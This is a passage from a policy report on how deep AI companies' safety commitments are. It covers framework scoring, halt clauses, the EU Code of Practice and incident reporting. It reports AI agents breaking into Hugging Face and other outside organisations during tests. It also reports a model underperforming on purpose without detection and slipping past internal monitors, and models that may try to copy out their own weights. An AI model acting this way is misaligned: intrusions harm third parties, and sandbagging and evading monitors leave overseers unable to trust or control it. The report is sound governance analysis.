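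People also disagree about whom to trust with the job. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Requiring companies to admit several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the open letter suggests, would help with this. It would do less to address the problem Krywko described in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

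Evaluators with enough access and freedom to speak could raise most of the 1s in the table to 2, and regular public reports could raise some of them to 3. The promise on societal risk research would stay at 0 because it doesn't specify how much power the company must give its trust and safety team, so an evaluator couldn't tell whether it was kept even after interviewing everyone on the team.

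## What do the safety frameworks written under the Seoul pledge bind companies to?

Companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to set risk thresholds and to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below them. Each company then decided in its safety framework where those thresholds lie, which safeguards it must have, and who in the company judges whether the safeguards are good enough. What the pledge requires of OpenAI, for example, depends on which version of OpenAI's framework is in force, because companies may revise their frameworks if they explain the change. A revision can therefore make a company's commitment deeper or shallower without changing the wording of the pledge.

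### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The most detailed scoring of these documents comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (safeguards and security), and governance.

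A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the criterion to the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones. For example, Meta got 75 percent on describing how much risk it will accept because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area. Google DeepMind got 10 percent because it referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

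| Company | Overall (percent) | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 28 | 13 | 7 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 |
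| Nvidia | 16 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The median score is 18 percent. A company that matched its peers' best score on every criterion would reach 54 percent, so the industry already has much stronger commitments, spread across different companies. But 16 of the 65 best scores come from companies other than the five developers with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues point out that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

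All twelve frameworks share some gaps. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. None promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The ranking depends partly on the weights. By this reference's calculation, without the governance group OpenAI would lead with about 33 percent, Anthropic would have 29 percent, and G42 would drop from third place to fifth. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses.

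Stelling and colleagues admit three larger limits. They scored what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document may score lower than a careless one with a detailed document. They checked whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process is good, so a company can score well for defining a threshold far too high. Scoring also involved judgment, although several researchers reviewed the scores and the researchers published their reasons for each. The reviewers worked until few disagreements were left, which doesn't show how often two people scoring separately would have agreed.

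SaferAI rates Meta a point above Google DeepMind, but the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, and the Future of Life Institute also rated Google DeepMind higher. Those two ratings count safety research and other evidence beyond the framework. SaferAI's narrower scope is better for judging what a company has bound itself to.

### An ideal is not a baseline

SaferAI measured how far each framework falls short of good risk management. Depth is measured from the company's baseline, so the two can differ completely.

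Amazon got the highest score of any company for security measures, 74 percent, largely because its framework describes them in nearly three pages of detail, naming particular encryption standards. But the framework, as METR quotes it, presents these measures as "our current practices". Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and has to secure its servers with or without a pledge. On the scale for effective cost, most of those three pages would score 0, or perhaps 1 for ruling out weaker security later.

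A short promise can also require a lot of a company. Microsoft says in one sentence that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and keeping that promise could mean losing a major product. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft no more than 25 percent for its policy on halting, but gave 50 percent to xAI, which says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". On the scale used here for force of wording, the order would be reversed, with Microsoft scoring 2 and xAI scoring 0.

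SaferAI's scores are closer to the ideal definition of depth, the share of all possible benefits that an agreement captures, which Downs and colleagues set aside as impractical. They are useful for that purpose, since a rise from 18 to 30 percent would mean that a framework had become more complete. An analyst would still need to know what the company was doing before.

### How many frameworks contain a halt

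METR took a simpler approach and recorded which elements each framework contains. Its December 2025 count covers the same twelve companies.

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

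Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul text calls for all three, so by this count fewer than a third of its twenty signatories had written the framework they promised. Cohere had published a framework, but it had none of the three. Cohere said it left out some of the risks that other companies cover because research on them lacked mature methods and clear threat models.

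Even the count of six may be too high. METR counted Nvidia as having conditions for halting development based on a reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause is necessary.

### Three halt clauses compared

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three leading developers to have frameworks, and their halt clauses differ considerably. The scores are this report's interpretation.

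| Framework | What the clause requires | Force of wording | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Pause training of equally or more capable models until the required security is in place | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | No unilateral promise to pause | None | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Halt development at the "Critical" level until adequate safeguards are specified | 2 | 2 |
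| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Release only after an internal body accepts the safety case | 2 | 2 |

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, if a model needed stricter protection than the company could provide at once, the chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, for a security failure, delete its weights. Meanwhile, it would not train any model as capable. Company officials judged each step, which keeps the force score at 2, but the intended sequence was clear.

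OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, where it could create a new kind of severe threat, also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume development once it has specified the safeguards, before putting them in place, although another passage requires them to reduce the risk sufficiently during development. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

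Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework describes when a model poses an acceptable risk for further development or deployment, and introduces the conditions with "if, for example". It never explicitly requires development to stop otherwise, so readers have to infer that. This would score 0 for force on development, since the sentence only gives permission. The rule on release is firmer. The company revised the framework again in spring 2026, so these scores apply only to the 2025 version.

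### Clauses that depend on rivals

All three companies' 2025 frameworks let them take competitors' behavior into account. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, let the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already create.

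OpenAI attached the most conditions to reducing its safeguards in response to a rival. It may do so only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, judges that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the reduction, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", and that safety experts were split over the new version.

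These clauses make a promise to halt much less demanding, because holding back a model hurts a company most when a rival is already selling a similar one. Stelling and colleagues report a concern among researchers that companies could lower their standards together, each using the others as justification. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds would put careful developers at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

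OpenAI's last condition limits how far safeguards can fall. If every developer had to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals', the one with the weakest safeguards could never use the clause, and the others could drop only to just above its level. But one capable developer that had made no such promise could still set that level for everyone else.

### What else changed in 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from its framework. OpenAI argued that persuasion needed solutions across society and didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. That definition starts at thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The revision also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research and made AI self-improvement one of three categories with binding thresholds. The framework also began to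 cover harm that a model causes by itself while the company uses it internally.

Critics disagreed more about the new framework's merits than about its contents. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said it handles internal use much better than before, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. An earlier version had included a program for finding new categories of risk, and SaferAI gave the new version almost no credit in that area.

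Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, which allowed a direct comparison:

- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a model that accelerates AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new text compares it only with "historical rates".
- It had named three internal councils that could review decisions, and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".
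- xAI had said it would have outsiders test its safeguards. In the August 2025 version it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications.
- xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, and now "may notify" it.

Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's draft contained capability thresholds that were missing from the final version. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them. Drafts can change, and companies can learn that an early threshold was badly chosen. But neither company gave clear reasons for its changes, although the Seoul pledge requires companies to publish their reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the changes fixed mistakes or weakened the commitments.

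xAI did keep one sharp number. It would not deploy a system that lied half the time or more on MASK, a test of whether models are honest under pressure. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a week after publishing this limit, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, which tracks such cases, and argues that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that carry out tasks by themselves. The limit would score 3 or 4 for precision. Anyone could see that 71.9 is more than 50, and xAI was left arguing about scope.

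### Anthropic gives up its unilateral pause

Anthropic made the largest single change. Earlier versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary protections were in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with safety roadmaps, regular risk reports, and commitments that depend more on what rival developers do, according to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*.

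Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer pauses and others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Gallagher quotes a different reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

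Karnofsky argues that when the same company promises to halt and judges whether the trigger has occurred, honest judgment becomes harder the more the company would lose by halting. With no outside judge, a clause that would require a very large sacrifice may therefore lead to worse measurements and no halts. An outside judge would remove much of that pressure, but every framework scores 0 for delegation on its halt clause.

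The argument about unilateral restraint assumes that rivals would carry on regardless, are close behind, and take less care. It is weaker for a developer with a long lead, and it supports a promise conditional on rivals' behavior better than it supports no firm promise. The AI Monitor called the argument serious but said it also shows why a company shouldn't have the final say, since a promise that the company can renegotiate under pressure may fail just when it is needed. Gallagher concluded that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and noted that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

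This largely fits the enforcement view of treaties. There was no penalty for breaking the demanding promise, and it was dropped when keeping it started to look burdensome.

Whether Anthropic also departed from the Seoul pledge depends on how the "evolve" clause is read. On the narrow reading, the company is still bound by its Seoul promise to halt, even if its own framework no longer repeats it. On the broad reading, it was free to change its approach because it published its reasons. Stelling and colleagues contrasted those extensive public reasons with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic may therefore have met the duty to explain its changes better than its rivals did, while giving up the most demanding commitment any of them had made.

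Coders now also have to check which document they are reading, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second framework to address legal duties. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond what the law requires. Gallagher described Anthropic's legal document as much thinner than its voluntary policy.

### What happened when OpenAI reached "Critical"

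OpenAI had already faced one dispute over its framework's wording. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for large-scale internal use. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. The critics' reading, that the requirement applies regardless of such autonomy, is more natural because the requirement itself contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading has a little support, since the description of the risk, in the adjacent column of the same table, mentions such autonomy.

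A much more demanding clause may apply to OpenAI's next model, Astra. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that the forthcoming model might have reached that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the company as saying it could not rule this out but had not made a final decision.

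OpenAI was already slowing down because its AI agents had broken into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during an earlier test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

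OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical rating and the company's judgment that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after first deciding that the model might be Critical.

| What the April 2025 framework required | What OpenAI says it did | What outsiders can confirm |
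|---|---|---|
| Assess whether the model is Critical | Rated it Critical after tests on a hardened browser and operating system | Testers with enough access can try the model themselves |
| Extra safeguards during development | Isolated its research systems and, from 7 August, monitored all Astra use that involved tools | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
| Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls | Little beyond OpenAI's account |
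| Sufficient safeguards before release | Strengthened refusals, monitoring and limits on access | Testers can attack the safeguards, but the framework sets no pass mark |
| Publish test results and the reasons for release | Published a safety overview and a system card | Anyone can read them |

The rating itself counts in OpenAI's favor. Astra built a series of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and took control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. The first definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, so a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not enough. Karnofsky's worry about pressure to deny a capability did not come true here, at least not in the final decision.

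It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. Some work on Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated the model Critical, and that by the time it did, it had specified the safeguards. The framework also requires extra protection for models "forecasted" to reach that level, but it does not require a halt for them. A breach of the wording would therefore be very difficult to prove. But a reader who took "halt further development" literally in 2025 would probably have expected OpenAI to do more.

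The framework gave no details of what a Critical standard would involve. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it announced the rating on 1 September. The company had apparently settled the standard and judged itself against it in the same few weeks. Its 2025 statement would score 0 for force because OpenAI wrote only that it "expected" to update the framework.

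OpenAI published many test results for the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. But the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so nobody can say whether a 91.5 percent refusal rate is enough, particularly as other layers of protection should catch some of what the model fails to refuse.

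OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second line of defense, so this result weakens the case for release, even though Astra misbehaved less in other tests. The company deserves some credit for publishing it.

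The episode also provides rare evidence of the effective cost of such a clause. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored models. A significant delay scores 3 on the scale for effective cost. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the framework, since OpenAI would have had to secure its systems after the Hugging Face break-in anyway. The clearest effect of the threshold is the extra monitoring that OpenAI added on 7 August, because the company tied it directly to the possible Critical rating. A fair range for the clause's effective cost in this case is 1 to 3.

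More outsiders may soon be able to check. The embedded assessors that OpenAI engaged in November arrived more than ten weeks after the release. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they also include Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can test whether the safeguards work now, but they would need OpenAI's internal records to establish what it paused in August and what it knew when it restarted.

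## Is the EU Code of Practice deeper than the voluntary pledges?

Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but the Code is tied to binding law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models (models that can perform many tasks) in the EU. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

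The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers mostly the same topics as the Seoul pledge. It applies only to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text and a statement by the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

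The European Commission, which enforces these duties through its AI Office, said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, making enforcement more predictable for them. Signing isn't a complete defense, since under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

An analyst can therefore choose between two baselines. One is a world without the Act, in which case the Code's depth is everything it requires beyond existing practice. The other is complying with the Act in some other way. Signing may then add no burden, because the Commission offers the Code as the option with less paperwork, which makes the commitment shallow almost by design. The scores below use the first baseline because it allows a fairer comparison with Seoul.

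### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories appear on the list.

| Position on the Code | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
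| Signed Safety and Security only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not listed | 01.ai, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

A company missing from the list has not necessarily refused to sign, because it may have no model that falls under the Act. xAI must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

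### The two texts compared

Each cell gives the Seoul score first and the Code's second. The Seoul scores for outside evaluation and weight security are based on the promise to implement best practices, which include external red-teaming and protection of unreleased weights. The Seoul score for reports to a government is based on the advice to share details with trusted actors. The Seoul commitments include no promise to report incidents. All the scores are unchecked, and those for effective cost are especially uncertain.

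| Subject | Legal force | Force of wording | Precision | Delegation | Effective cost | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | 1 → 2 | 2 → 4 | 2 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 0–2 → 0–2 | 3 → 2 |
| Outside evaluation | 1 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 0–2 → 1–2 | 1 → 2 |
| Incident reporting | None → 2 | None → 3 | None → 2 | None → 3 | None → 1 | None → 1 |
| Weight security | 1 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 0–2 → 0–2 | 1 → 1 |
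| Reports to a government | 1 → 2 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 1–2 | 1 → 2 |

The Code scores 2 for legal force because it isn't binding, but following it counts towards showing compliance with the AI Act, which is. Some of the Act's duties, such as reporting serious incidents, would score 4.

### What the wording adds

**Thresholds.** Measure 4.1 of the Code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, a company whose model had reached the highest tier would have no further tier to monitor for. The Code also requires a safety margin and estimates of when the company's models will reach the next tier.

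Companies still choose how much risk to accept, so a stricter coder could leave the precision score at 2. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that setting risk tiers in advance keeps companies from freely adjusting their tolerance before a release. That may be too optimistic, since a company can revise its framework. But it must record how and why it made the change, keep the framework "state-of-the-art", and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days.

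The Code requires a company to have independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the company must normally give other independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

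The White House text on weight security did not specify which attackers a company should be able to stop. The Code requires protection against a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Companies must also plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. The Code lists specific measures, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, but a company may substitute others that achieve the same objective. The commitment does not apply to any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

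By the time a company puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report justifying that decision. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

Neither voluntary pledge set a deadline for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, so this rule would have changed the dispute over it. The Code lets a company delay its full report by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Google published its card 16 business days after the release. The Act also counts free products as being on the market, so calling the release "experimental" would probably not have exempted Google.

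But the public may see less under the Code. The Seoul commitments required companies to publish their frameworks, whereas the Code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral and IBM signed both texts, yet neither had published a framework by December 2025. If they have models that fall under the chapter, they could satisfy the Code with a framework that only the AI Office reads. Thresholds therefore score lower for verifiability under the Code than under the Seoul commitments.

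### What the regulator and the fines add

The largest gap in the table is in delegation, and it comes mostly from the AI Act rather than the Code's wording. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can demand information and fine companies that give incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. A company remains subject to these powers if it leaves the Code.

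The AI Office's powers matter most for the promise to halt. Under Measure 4.2, signatories will proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". As with the Seoul commitments, the company decides whether they are. But the AI Office can now disagree and act on its own view. Because an outsider can judge whether the condition is met, the force of the promise rises from 2 to 3.

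Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict market access and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A fine may allow a deeper rule to last, as in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, though it does not directly add depth.

The developer in the earlier example would lose $2 billion by halting a model. If its worldwide revenue were $40 billion (an invented figure), the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, so it would gain by releasing the model even if it were certain to pay the maximum. The power to take the model off the European market is the stronger deterrent, because the developer would also lose some of the sales it had broken the rule to make.

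The AI Office also needs people who can use these powers. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The chairs who drafted the chapter wanted a safety unit of 100 and warned that the office would struggle to hire leading experts without much higher pay.

### How much of it were companies already doing?

The most direct test of depth is to compare the Code with what companies did before it. In April 2025, Stelling, Yang and colleagues did this for the third draft in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

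This suggests the drafters mostly collected existing practices instead of inventing new ones. It is weaker evidence about any single company, because a measure can have precedents at five developers and still be new to a sixth. A relevant passage also might not describe everything a measure requires, and the researchers said their comparison did not indicate legal compliance. The final text also differs from the draft.

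Most of the frameworks that METR examined already had capability thresholds, so rewriting these as the measurable tiers the Code requires would be minor work for most of those companies. Cohere's framework had none, so the requirement would demand considerably more of Cohere if it has a model that falls under the chapter.

In at least two places, the Code goes beyond what companies had promised. It largely requires them to let outside evaluators publish without interference, and SaferAI's review found no framework that promised this. It also names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, three months before the Code added this requirement.

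The Code is therefore much more legalized than the Seoul pledge but probably only somewhat deeper for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. It could be much deeper for a signatory with an advanced model and little existing safety process. The Code also makes it harder for all signatories to back out of their commitments later.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). For models already on the market when the duties took effect, enforcement starts in August 2027 (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

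| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it can restrict, withdraw or recall models |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests over hacking by their AI agents |
| November | The Commission asks both companies further questions |
| 6 December | Press reports say that formal investigations could open that month |

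More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No voluntary pledge gave anyone the authority to demand answers from so many developers at once.

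Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reserved a recall for "extreme cases".

The incidents were the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations, both during safety tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

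Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could lead to fines. As of early December, the AI Office had asked many questions but had not announced a penalty, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will interpret the Code.

### Which incidents must a company report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. It did not report at least two others, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one incident, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May 2026 and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw.

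OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly, but acknowledged that the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

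The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. It defines these incidents by their results, such as a death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that mainly exposes the answers to a test does not clearly match any of these results.

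The Code is clearer about when companies must report incidents. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The Hugging Face case fits the cybersecurity category well, but the RubyGems case is harder to classify. If the agents tried to break in and failed, the incident would probably count as a near miss under the Code, which a company must consider when it reviews its safeguards but need not report by any deadline. If the agents did only what OpenAI described, there may have been nothing to report.

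The deadlines are exact, but they start only once an incident counts as serious, so the provision scores 2 for precision.

A separate argument could exclude such incidents altogether. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, and Constantin reported that lawyers think this means the AI Office has no authority over testing. But the Code covers a model's entire life, including development. If the lawyers are right, a signatory's promises about unreleased models would have no more legal force than the Seoul pledge. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the legislators probably had planned trials in mind, not a model that escapes from a simulation. The Hugging Face case is more complicated because the agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

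*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Binding law can evidently be as unclear as a voluntary pledge. But the AI Office can interpret the law and a court can review its interpretation, whereas each Seoul signatory interprets its own pledge.

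### California enforces what companies write

California's SB 53 relies more heavily on commitments that companies write themselves. It requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

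The law thereby raises a framework's legal force from 1 to 4 without changing its wording, but leaves the other measures largely to the company. It requires the framework to cover subjects such as thresholds and safeguards, but does not set the thresholds. If a framework says the company "may" pause a dangerous model, the law does not require the company to pause it.

This could tempt companies to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for at least 20 days, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both test a model for 15 days, only the first has clearly violated its framework. The more precise promise adds legal risk without any legal benefit, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer one.

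Anthropic's separate legal framework, which is less substantial than its voluntary policy, may be an early sign of this. Having two documents preserves the more ambitious text but makes it harder for the attorney general to enforce. It doesn't prove that the law weakened anything, since Anthropic might have revised its voluntary policy anyway. Scoring frameworks from before and after January 2026 with the same codebook would be a better test.

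Legislators can limit the temptation by setting minimum content for frameworks. The Code does this more than SB 53, because a framework without measurable tiers would not satisfy it, even if the company faithfully followed the rest. A company under the Code could still reduce its risk of a breach by choosing higher tiers.

SB 53 would probably not have settled the incident dispute. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined SB 53 alongside similar laws in New York and Illinois. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

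They concluded that the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify for mandatory reporting, because nobody had been hurt and public information didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They also point out that the law requires a company to report an incident only once it knows how dangerous the incident was, although the purpose of reporting is to find that out. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than a date and a short summary.

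### What companies objected to

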